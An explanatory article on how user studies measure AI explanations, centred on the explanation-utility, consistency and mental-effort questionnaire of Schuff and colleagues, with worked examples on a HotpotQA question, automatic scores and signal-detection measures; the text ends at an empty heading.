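# Explanation utility, consistency and mental effort as human-subject measures of AI explanations

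## What a user study of AI explanations measures

Explainable AI is AI research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. It produces explanations, such as a colour overlay on a text or a paragraph of reasons, which a system presents with its answer. In a user study of these explanations, researchers show participants a system's answers, with or without explanations, and record what the participants think of them, what they do with them, or both.

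User studies are rare for a field that aims to explain AI to people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability or interpretability, of which only 128 (0.7 per cent) included a study with people.

Researchers who recruit participants often want to know whether an explanation helps a person judge if the answer is correct, whether it helps the person understand how the model reached the answer, and how much mental effort the judgement took. Hendrik Schuff and colleagues collected ratings of all three in a 2022 study.

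### One answer, four kinds of explanation

HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, includes the question "What is the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle ..." Ghanzi is a town in Botswana, the desert is the Kalahari, and the expected answer is 900,000 km². *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates one common form of explanation for text with this question, but other forms can be applied to it as well.

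Highlights mark the input words that mattered most to the model. In the Wikipedia passages about Ghanzi and its surroundings, "Kalahari Desert" and the figure for the area might appear in dark orange and everything else in pale yellow. Each colour represents a number that researchers compute from the model. They may use the attention weights, which determine how strongly each word influences the model's processing of the others.

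Supporting facts are whole sentences that the system selects from its source text. Two are enough in this example, one placing Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's extent.

A free-text reason is a sentence or two that the system composes itself, such as "Ghanzi lies in the Kalahari, and the Kalahari covers 900,000 km²." A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. In it, the model might identify which desert the question is about, search for its area, discard a figure that belongs to the town, and then give the result. The two can look alike on screen, but a trace can influence the answer because it comes first, whereas a reason written after the answer cannot. In either order, the text may not describe what the model computed.

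Studies of chatbots have added other kinds of explanation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a chatbot's statements about a dataset with citations, some with code, and some with no explanation. For the Ghanzi answer, a citation would link the figure to the Kalahari article.

### Why a reader asks these three questions

An explanation's utility is how far it helps a user decide whether to accept the system's answer. Someone who asks for the area of the desert Ghanzi is in and gets "900,000 km²" has to accept or reject that figure, presumably without knowing the area of the Kalahari. Schuff and colleagues print a real system's prediction for this question in which the answer was right but the supporting facts were not. One sentence placed Ghanzi in the Kalahari and the other gave the size of Ghanzi. A reader could not confirm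 the answer from these because the sentence with the desert's area was missing.

A reader of the same pair of sentences may also wonder whether the system confused the town with the desert and got the right number by luck. Explanation consistency measures how much an explanation helps a person understand how the model reached its answer. It matters most to people who will use the system again, because a correct answer reached by luck is weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

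A user study also measures mental effort because checking an explanation takes work. HotpotQA systems work from parts of ten Wikipedia articles, and a system could show all of that text as its explanation. The text would contain the evidence, but the reader would have to find it.

### From a construct to a number

Utility is a construct, a property that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. They therefore need an operationalisation, which is a concrete item, task or recording that stands for the construct. For the Ghanzi answer, one operationalisation is to ask participants whether they agree or disagree with the statement "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct". Another is to show people a mixture of right and wrong answers with explanations and count how many they judge correctly.

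The name of a construct is a poor guide to which of these a study used. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) also reports on "explanation utility", but its participants rated how complete and coherent the explanations were. A complete and coherent explanation can still accompany a wrong answer. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) defines "explanation usefulness" as perceived usefulness for understanding the system, which is closer to explanation consistency than to utility as defined here.

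A single study may also measure one construct in several ways. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants worked with an AI agent that edited spreadsheets and explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers scored depth of understanding by counting the relevant segments in each explanation. They also gave participants a questionnaire and logged clicks and corrections. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the explainable-AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, urged researchers to report operational definitions of their measures. Without these definitions, readers cannot tell whether two results on "utility" or "understanding" concern the same thing.

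### What people report and what they do

The agreement rating is a perceived measure because participants report their own judgement or experience. The share of answers they judge correctly is a behavioural measure because researchers compute it from what participants do. Suppose the system had answered the Ghanzi question with the size of the town and shown the sentence that contains it. A hurried reader sees that the number matches the answer, finds the explanation helpful, and wrongly accepts the answer. This raises the perceived measure but lowers the behavioural one.

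Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, designed an experiment around this kind of gap. They had 189 people practise choosing the age at which hypothetical Americans should start to draw Social Security, the state pension. After each practice case, one third received an informative explanation, for instance that this person would live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. Another third received an empty explanation, essentially that the best age was the one that paid the most. The rest received none. In a test without help, the mean error was 2.52 years per choice after informative explanations and 3.05 years after empty ones, a statistically significant difference. People who had seen no explanations had a mean error of 2.87 years.

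Both groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on subjective ratings alone, but their evidence is strongest for satisfaction. They also asked people to rate whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios, which is closer to the questions of interest here. For those ratings, they could establish neither a difference nor equivalence between the groups. People who gave higher ratings for understanding did make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), although Shymanski and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doing well makes people rate explanations more favorably.

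*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations of an AI were and had participants predict the AI's decisions in 20 test trials. With fully correct explanations, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40 per cent when explanations were 70 per cent correct and 37 per cent when they were 55 per cent correct. Accuracy in the prediction test was also substantially lower at both levels, and the ratings fell more gradually than accuracy did. Even at 85 per cent correctness, most of the ratings had almost no correlation with how well the same people predicted.

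Perceived measures are still necessary because, as Schuff and colleagues point out, people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it would have helped them.

### Items, designs and the quality of a measure

Most perceived measures consist of Likert items, which are statements that participants rate on an ordered scale of agreement. For example, annotators in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) rated the trustworthiness and coherence of language models' explanations on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers often average several items on the same construct into one score, as Shymanski and colleagues did with three statements per construct.

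In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one version of the system, and researchers compare the groups. The pension experiment used this design, with 63 people in each group. In a within-subject design, every participant sees all versions. In the *SimXAI* study (2026), for example, 30 lay people each used two conversational explanation systems, so each person served as their own comparison. Within-subject designs need fewer participants, but what people learn or come to expect from the first system can carry over to the second.

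A measure is reliable if it gives stable results. For example, a person who rates the Ghanzi explanation 6 today should not rate it 2 tomorrow. For a scale made up of several items, researchers commonly report Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the answers to those items rise and fall together. *SPHERE* (2025) surveys 39 papers on human-AI systems, only one of which reported alpha.

A measure is valid if it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Participants might consistently give the Ghanzi explanation a 6 because the sentences read well, and the rating would then be reliable without measuring utility. Two constructs can also be hard to separate, as in the fake-review study in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026). Its decision-support scale includes the item "The explanation helped me make a better decision", and its persuasiveness scale includes "The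 explanation influenced my opinion about the review more." A reader could sincerely agree with both after a bad explanation persuaded them of the wrong verdict.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Everything so far concerns an explanation's effect on its reader. Whether the explanation is true of the model is a separate issue. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual version of this distinction, in which faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

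A system could ignore Ghanzi and return whichever figure in square kilometres is nearest to the word "desert". If it then displayed the two correct supporting facts, they would be just as convincing as before. Schuff and colleagues illustrate this by keeping an explanation fixed and replacing the system behind it with one that decides differently. The explanation is no longer faithful, but it is just as plausible because its text has not changed. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the harm, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that setting.

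They conclude from this that evaluations of faithfulness should never use human ratings of explanation quality. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with.

An explanation can improve users' decisions, and so have real utility, without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model decides. The problem is worse for explanation consistency, where a high rating means that participants feel they understand how the model reached its answer, even though the process they have in mind may never have taken place.

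Human participants can still play some role. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention simulation tasks, in which people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Wrong predictions count against the explanation. The evidence comes from people's predictions, not their opinions of the explanation.

They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and this graded view, and adds that a check on faithfulness is useful only if the explanation could fail it. For example, if a method's explanations stay the same after the model's internal weights are randomised, the method cannot have been explaining the model.

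### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) classified evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The randomisation check needs no participants, while the pension experiment had 189.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants and uses a formal score as a proxy for quality. For supporting facts, the usual score measures overlap with the sentences that human annotators chose. In the flawed Ghanzi prediction, one of the two sentences shown was right (precision ½), and one of the two right sentences was shown (recall ½). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives ½. F1 would also be ½ if the system had kept the sentence with the Kalahari's area and dropped the one that locates Ghanzi, even though the reader would then at least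 have found the area.

Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might see the Ghanzi question with its answer and supporting facts and judge whether the answer is correct, with no consequences if they are wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own examples include choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output, and identifying what change to the input would change the output.

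Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. For the Ghanzi system, editors at an atlas publisher could check figures with its help while researchers count the errors that reach print. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, namely how much explanations from other humans would have helped with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the most direct evidence and costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider automatic scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or property the scores stand for.

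### The weight of self-reports

Utility, consistency and mental effort all concern a person, so studying them requires participants. Most studies rely on what participants say about themselves, though this isn't necessary. Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies from 2016 to 2023. Only 26 evaluated the explanation itself, by its usefulness or by satisfaction with it, and all but one of those did so entirely by questionnaire. One of the 17 questionnaires on explanation usefulness and one of the 15 on satisfaction were validated, meaning that earlier research had tested whether they measure what they should.

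Their search terms required words such as "user experience" or "user feedback", which probably favoured studies with questionnaires. For *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader search for experiments on AI and explanations in leading outlets for information systems and human-computer interaction. The 107 papers they found still leaned towards questionnaires. Researchers had measured the quality of explanations and the sufficiency of their information only through ratings. They had measured understanding through ratings, knowledge tests and simulation tasks, and cognitive load through ratings, eye-tracking and memory performance. The main exception was acceptance of the AI's advice, which they mostly measured by counting what users did. Few had measured how well people performed the task.

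## The questionnaire that asked about utility, consistency and mental effort together

Research groups submit question-answering systems to HotpotQA's public leaderboard. A system's rank depends on joint-F1, an automatic score that combines the quality of its answers with the quality of its supporting facts. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, doubted that a higher joint-F1 meant more helpful explanations, and wrote a short questionnaire to test this. That questionnaire was the starting point for the 2022 one on utility, consistency and mental effort.

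### Joint-F1, LocA and FARM

Joint-F1 extends F1 from the supporting facts to the answer, where precision and recall count matching words instead of sentences. It is the F1 of two products:

joint precision = answer precision × fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × fact recall

In the flawed Ghanzi prediction, precision and recall were 1 for the answer and ½ for the supporting facts, so joint-F1 is ½. If the system had shown the same two sentences but answered with the size of the town, the unit "km²" would still match half of the expected answer. Joint precision and recall would each be ½ × ½, so joint-F1 would be ¼. The explanation would be more useful despite the lower score, because a careful reader could find the system's figure in the text and see that it belongs to the town, whereas the figure for the desert was nowhere in the explanation.

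Schuff and colleagues therefore proposed two scores for how well the explanation fits the answer the system actually gave, right or wrong. The answer-location score, LocA, depends on whether the answer appears in the supporting facts:

LocA = I / (A + O)

Here A is the number of answers, I the number that appear inside the supporting facts, and O the number that appear outside them. The baseline system, from 2019, had 67.5 per cent of its answers inside and 11.6 per cent outside. Some answers come from article titles and count as neither. The system's LocA was therefore 0.675 / 1.116, or about 0.60. If each answer is scored on its own, the correct Ghanzi answer without its evidence has a LocA of 0, and the wrong answer with its sentence has a LocA of 1.

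To compute the fact-removal score, FARM, researchers delete sentences from the source text and run the system again. If the explanation contains what the system used, deleting its sentences should change the answer, and deleting other sentences should not:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

In this formula, c_rel(k) is the share of answers that change when researchers delete up to *k* sentences from the explanation, and c_irr(k) is the share that change when they delete up to *k* sentences outside it. With *k* = 4, these shares were 77.1 per cent and 16.4 per cent for the baseline system, giving a FARM of 0.771 / 1.164, or 0.66. FARM is closer to a test of faithfulness than LocA, which only compares two outputs of the system.

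A system can also inflate its LocA to nearly 1 by showing the reader everything. One of the constructed systems in the 2022 study did this, with an average of 41 sentences per explanation, and its LocA was 0.998.

### The 2020 questionnaire

Forty people took part in the 2020 study, which used a between-subject design with four conditions. Each person saw outputs from the baseline system, from one of two modified versions meant to tie the explanation more closely to the answer, or from HotpotQA's human annotators. All of them judged answers to the same 25 questions.

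After each answer, participants said whether they thought it was correct and whether they had already known it. They then rated two statements on a five-point scale: "I am confident that my choice is correct" and "The given explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct". The second statement, which Schuff and colleagues labelled helpfulness, is almost word for word the same as the later utility item. At the end, participants rated four more statements on a five-point scale, about trust in the system, relevant and irrelevant information in the explanations, and satisfaction.

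The yes-or-no judgements also gave the researchers a behavioural measure. The two modified systems raised the share of answers that participants judged correctly by about 11 and 9 per cent over the baseline. Joint-F1 ranked the three systems in the opposite order. LocA and FARM(4) did better on one type of error, since systems that scored higher on them led participants to accept fewer wrong answers.

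This is weak evidence for the new scores. Two unrelated rankings of three systems match exactly one time in six and are exact opposites one time in six. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 automatic scores with ten human measures, so chance would have produced many such matches. The study is better evidence that joint-F1 can mislead, because one clear reversal is enough to show that.

### Where the consistency item came from

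In the 2020 paper, Schuff and colleagues wrote that explanations should let users assess correctness and understand the system's reasoning process. The eight items in their questionnaire covered only correctness, not how the model reached its answer or mental effort. In 2022 they nevertheless described the new consistency item as similar to the 2020 study and to a study by Mahsan Nourani's group. The printed questionnaire doesn't support the comparison with the 2020 study, and the item is only loosely similar to the Nourani group's study.

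In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students pictures of cats and dogs with labels supposedly produced by a classifier. Some students also saw red boxes over the parts of the picture that had supposedly determined the label. There was no classifier, and the researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, either over informative features such as ears and snouts or over uninformative areas such as background trees. After each of 40 pictures, the students who saw boxes answered the question "How well does the highlighted area explain the computer's answer?" on a five-point scale.

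The question was mainly meant to make students look at the boxes. They rated the telling features much higher, as intended, but they could do so just by judging plausibility, such as whether a snout is a good reason to say "dog". The 2022 item is about participants' own understanding of how the model arrived at its answer, which is harder to report.

The 2020 study drew more clearly on Nourani and colleagues for overestimation, the gap between how accurate people think a system is and how accurate it is. In the picture study, students who saw boxes over uninformative areas underestimated the system's accuracy, even though the researchers had fixed the share of correct labels they saw at either 95 or 70 per cent.

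*Thought Flow Nets* (2021), a study from Schuff's group, is a closer model for the 2022 questionnaire. It evaluates a system that revises its answers step by step. Participants rated their understanding and the helpfulness of the output after each question, then rated usability and mental effort once for each system. The 2022 study divides its ratings the same way.

### The 2022 questionnaire

For the 2022 study, Schuff and colleagues obtained permission to use the predictions of 24 leaderboard systems and chose ten. They added five constructed systems to cover extreme cases:

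- correct answers with the annotators' supporting facts
- correct answers with random facts
- random answers with the annotators' facts
- random answers with random facts
- correct answers with all the text the system had received

Seventy-five workers in the United States took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with five assigned to each system. Each worker rated 25 answers to questions from a pool of 100. Workers were told to rely on the explanation and not to search the internet. Two attention checks filtered out people who did not read the questions or explanations.

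| Measure | Wording | Scale | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | "The answer is correct." | 2 options, incorrect or correct | After each answer |
| Explanation utility | "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." | 7 points, strongly disagree to strongly agree | After each answer |
| Explanation consistency | "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer." | 7 points, same labels | After each answer |
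| Usability (UMUX) | "This system's capabilities meet my requirements." | 7 points, same labels | Once, at the end |
| Usability (UMUX) | "Using this system is a frustrating experience." | 7 points, same labels | Once, at the end |
| Usability (UMUX) | "This system is easy to use." | 7 points, same labels | Once, at the end |
| Usability (UMUX) | "I have to spend too much time correcting things with this system." | 7 points, same labels | Once, at the end |
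| Mental effort (Paas scale) | "Please rate the mental effort required to decide if the system's answer is correct." | 9 points, very, very low to very, very high mental effort | Once, at the end |

The study software also recorded the time each answer took, and the final page had a box for comments.

UMUX, the Usability Metric for User Experience, is a general questionnaire that Finstad published in 2010. Researchers reverse the two negative items, count each item from 0 to 6, and convert the total to a score out of 100. Someone who answers 6, 2, 6 and 3 gets 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 19 points out of 24, which converts to a score of 79. None of the four items mentions explanations, and the one about correcting things suits this study poorly because participants had nothing to correct.

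The timing of the questions affected how much data each item produced. Utility and consistency each received 1,875 ratings, or 125 per system, while mental effort received only 75, or five per system. If one of those five people had answered 8 instead of 3, the system's average mental effort rating would have risen by one point.

Schuff and colleagues also stopped asking whether participants already knew the answer. In 2020 they had excluded responses where participants did. Without this question, a participant who knows the area of the Kalahari can judge the answer correctly and quickly, regardless of the explanation.

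The questionnaire measures utility, consistency and mental effort with a single item each. In his doctoral thesis, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, Schuff (2024) developed and validated a scale of several items for a related construct, how predictable a system seems to its users.

### Effort to decide, not effort to read

For the mental-effort item, participants rated the effort of deciding whether the answer was correct, not how hard the explanation was to follow. Reading the explanation is part of that effort, but a short explanation can be easy to read and still leave the decision hard. For example, a reader takes in the two sentences in the flawed Ghanzi prediction within seconds, but may then spend much longer looking for a figure that isn't there.

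*Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for AI recommendations on very small screens, measured these kinds of effort separately. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much mental effort they had spent deciding whether to accept the recommendation, understanding how the model makes recommendations, and reading the explanation. The 2022 questionnaire lacks the question about reading, which is needed to find out whether a long explanation tires its readers.

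The effort of deciding also depends on whether the answer is correct. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants rated the quality, helpfulness and mental effort of explained answers. They reported significantly less effort when the AI's answer was correct, while the type of explanation made no significant difference. In the 2022 study, a single effort rating covers 25 answers, some right and some wrong. A system could therefore get a better effort rating simply by being right more often, even if its explanations were no easier to use.

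### How the automatic scores compared with the ratings

By 2022, Schuff and colleagues had a broader reason for asking people. Researchers were competing for higher automatic scores on the assumption that users would benefit, and hardly anyone had checked. Schuff and colleagues tested this assumption for HotpotQA by correlating the scores with people's ratings using Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. τ runs from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on three pairs out of four.

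Most of the correlations were below 0.5. Joint-F1 had a moderate correlation with explanation consistency, but no score was a good substitute for the explanation ratings. LocA, now computed by searching for the answer's text in the explanation, could also differ sharply from joint-F1. The system S2G-large had a joint-F1 of 0.72 and a LocA of 0.12, the lowest of the ten real systems that people rated, yet participants put it third of the ten for usability. FARM was left out this time because it requires running the system again, and the study used stored predictions.

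Low correlations don't put all the blame on the scores. The ratings were noisy too, with only five participants per system and limited agreement between them, and a noisy rating cannot correlate strongly with anything. But earlier studies of other explanations had found much the same. Schuff and colleagues cite Kayser and others (2021), who compared ten scores with human ratings of free-text explanations for answers about images. The best average correlation was 0.29. Clinciu and others (2021) tried 11 scores on written explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilities, and the best reached 0.39. In that study people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82 with each other, so noise alone cannot explain the poor showing of the scores. (Both studies used Spearman's ρ, which usually gives somewhat larger values than Kendall's τ for the same data.)

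Part of the problem is that a good explanation may differ from the one the annotators chose. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen et al., 2021) compared automatic scores with full expert judgements for explanations that combine several facts. The automatic scores underestimated quality by up to 36 per cent, and by different amounts for different models, so they could also rank the models wrongly.

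Schuff and colleagues also found that as new systems joined the leaderboard, the correlations between joint-F1 and the ratings fell over successive 12-month windows, from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. They interpret this as Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. That may be right, but there were only ten real systems, so each window held few. Later systems probably also had more similar scores, and correlations tend to shrink when scores vary less, even if nobody has aimed for the measure.

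In the comment box, one participant wrote "I see why the model thought it" but added that the explanation offered no useful information, which amounts to high consistency and low utility. Another wrote "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true", which shows that people may mark an answer as incorrect merely because they lack proof that it is correct.

All ten systems in the study predate language models with reasoning traces, and the best real one had a joint-F1 of 0.77. Their scores and rankings are of historical interest. The questionnaire is still usable because its items refer only to an answer, an explanation and a model, so researchers can use them unchanged with a reasoning trace.

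### Simulated participants and model judges

Since studies with people are slow and expensive, several groups have tried replacing the participants with language models or other programs. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five published studies of explanations and gave them to 14 models that can process both text and images. They tested whether the models reproduced the human findings, mainly how the explanations ranked. The average Spearman correlation was 0.65, with GPT-5 mini highest at 0.88 and Gemma 3 27B lowest at 0.31.

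These numbers are not comparable with 0.29 or 0.39, although they are much higher. Three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, and with three conditions and no ties the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched the human order perfectly in a study where participants used explanations to improve a model, but the 95 per cent interval for that result was −1 to 1.

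Kenny and colleagues explain why a model might rank explanations correctly even if its ratings are wrong. The order stays correct as long as the model's errors on two explanations differ by less than the gap between the average human ratings. Suppose people give two explanations average utility ratings of 6.3 and 6.0. A model that rates both one point too low still ranks them correctly. If its rating is 1.3 too low for the better explanation and 0.9 too low for the other, it gives them 5.0 and 5.1 and reverses the order. Simulated participants are therefore least dependable for comparing similar explanations, which researchers often need to do.

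None of the five studies involved ratings of utility, consistency or mental effort. There are also specific reasons for caution with each. In one text-classification task, the models did so well without help that explanations could barely improve their performance. A current language model can probably give the area of the Kalahari without help too, so its judgement of the answer would reveal little about whether the supporting facts help someone who doesn't know it. A model can also pick a number on the Paas mental-effort scale, but it is unclear what that number would measure. Kenny and colleagues recommend using their method to complement user testing, not replace it.

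Researchers have also used language models to rate explanations directly. *Acorn* (2024) tested this on 3,500 free-text explanations that people had rated on several aspects of quality. Replacing one of the human ratings with a model's sometimes left the agreement between raters unchanged, but more often lowered it. Newer models may do better than the 2024 models tested.

*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) scored how well one model's reasoning trace carries over to other models. Traces with higher scores got higher ratings from people, although the comparison covered only four combinations of models. People rated qualities such as how clear the steps were and how easy they were to follow, which differ from utility.

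Simulation has a stronger case as preparation for a user study. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) built simulated users with explicit assumptions about how people learn and remember, to predict which properties of an explanation would matter for three tasks, such as checking whether an AI had relied on a forbidden feature. A study with real people then confirmed the predictions, though the simulated users were best at predicting the decisions of the top performers. They represent people who struggle with explanations less well, and those people may need explanations most. *ConSim* (2025) uses a simulatability test in which language models predict another model's outputs from its explanations, and also presents this as an approximation that can motivate studies with people.

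Researchers can also use simulated participants to test the questionnaire itself. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) used the reasoning traces of simulated respondents from different demographic groups to check whether they interpreted a question as intended. The consistency item would be a good candidate for this check, because some respondents may take "how the model came up with its answer" to mean the process inside the model, and others the evidence in the text. A seven-point rating doesn't show which interpretation a respondent used.

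## Explanation utility, or whether an explanation helps a person judge correctness

The utility item in the 2022 questionnaire concerns one decision, whether to accept or reject an answer. An explanation has utility if the reader makes that decision better with it than without it.

Helping a person reject a wrong answer counts as much toward utility as helping them accept a right one. Utility also depends on the reader, because even perfect supporting facts add nothing for a geographer who already knows the area of the Kalahari.

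### Usefulness, satisfaction, trust, persuasion and reliance

Explanation utility has a similar name to perceived usefulness, an older construct from research on technology acceptance, or why people take up new tools. In 1989 Fred Davis defined perceived usefulness as the degree to which people believe that a system would improve their job performance. An explanation can improve performance without helping anyone judge an answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had crowd workers classify reviews and answer logic questions with advice from an AI. In a sample of the workers' comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, 29 of them to skim the text faster and only 17 to check the AI's reasoning. Skimming saves time, so the explanations were useful in Davis's sense.

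Satisfaction is how content people are with an explanation or a system. Someone who learns from an explanation that the system has confused the Kalahari with the town of Ghanzi correctly rejects its answer, but still has no answer and may be quite dissatisfied. In the pension experiment, informative and empty explanations left people about equally satisfied, although the informative ones led to better choices.

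Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, and it usually builds over many answers. A reader who has seen the system get hundreds of questions right may accept the next answer without looking at the explanation. This reader's trust is high, but the explanation has no utility because it played no part in the decision.

Persuasion is the easiest of these to confuse with utility. A persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it (cited in Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*).

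Reliance is what people do with the AI's advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that researchers use two standards for appropriate reliance. The outcome-graded standard says people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The strategy-graded standard says they should follow whoever is more likely to be right. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent of the time, accepting all the AI's advice is an excellent strategy, even if its explanations are useless. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard because nobody knows the outcome in advance. Utility is closer to the outcome-graded standard, since it concerns whether the reader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

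Judging an answer also differs from producing one. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI names the object in a picture from 1,000 possibilities and is right only 10 per cent of the time. Its explanations let two people, Avery and Blake, always tell whether it is right. When it is wrong, they have to name the object themselves, which Avery can do 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Avery's final accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent. The explanations help both equally in judging the AI's answers, but Blake is less accurate overall because Blake is worse at naming the object unaided.

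### Accuracy, false acceptances and d′

The simplest behavioural measure of utility is how much an explanation raises the share of answers that people judge correctly. This share can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose people judge 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong, under three conditions:

| Condition | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Judged correctly | d′ | c |
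|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 | 21 | 72% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 | 27 | 71% | 0.62 | −1.59 |
| Checkable explanation | 60 | 9 | 81% | 1.59 | −0.27 |

Accuracy alone doesn't show the harm of the persuasive explanation. Accuracy falls only from 72 to 71 per cent, but people accept 27 wrong answers instead of 21. These false acceptances are often the most harmful errors, so Schuff and colleagues gave them particular attention in their 2020 study. Their two modified systems reduced false acceptances by about 6 and 9 per cent compared with the baseline.

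They measured overestimation as the share of answers that people accepted minus the share that were right. In the example, it is 84 − 70 = 14 points without an explanation, 25 points with the persuasive one and −1 with the checkable one. A value near zero does not show that people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because someone who accepted 70 answers at random would also have an overestimation of zero.

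The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") captures that ability. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions of right answers form one bell curve and those of wrong answers another, with the same spread. The reader accepts every answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

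d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of right answers that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Without an explanation, the hit rate is 63/70 = 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 21/30 = 0.70, which gives d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. If people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, the two rates are equal and d′ is 0.

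The same two rates give the position of the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means people lean towards accepting. The persuasive explanation mainly makes people more lenient, moving c from −0.90 to −1.59, and slightly lowers d′. The checkable explanation more than doubles d′. Accuracy combines the effects of changes in c and d′ into one number.

Accuracy also depends on how often the system is right. Suppose 95 of the 100 answers were right and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. They would then judge about 87 answers correctly without an explanation, 93 with the persuasive one and only 85 with the checkable one, because the checkable explanation makes them reject more right answers. d′ would not change. Real readers would probably accept answers more readily from such a reliable system, but accuracy alone can favour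 a persuasive explanation when errors are rare. Whether the extra rejections are worth it depends on how harmful a false acceptance is.

A practical drawback of d′ is that z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. Such rates are common when each participant judges only a few answers, so researchers have to adjust the rates or pool participants.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that also accounts for how hard each answer is to judge without help. They record whether a rater judges the answer correctly on its own, and then whether a rater who also sees the model's justification judges it correctly. They sort the answers into four groups by whether each is right or wrong and whether it was judged correctly without the justification. Their score, v_bal, is the average of raters' accuracy with justifications across the four groups, with each group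 weighted equally. A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong answers, which gives 0.5 however accurate the model is.

In the invented example, the checkable explanation might lead people to reject 14 of the 21 wrong answers they had accepted and 7 of the 9 they had rejected. They might accept 56 of the 63 right answers they had accepted and 4 of the 7 they had rejected. These counts add up to the acceptances in the table. v_bal is then (0.67 + 0.78 + 0.89 + 0.57) / 4, or about 0.73. The equal weights stop the easy cases from dominating the score, but also make the 7 right answers that people had rejected count as much as the 63 they had accepted.

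### Whether people know what helps them

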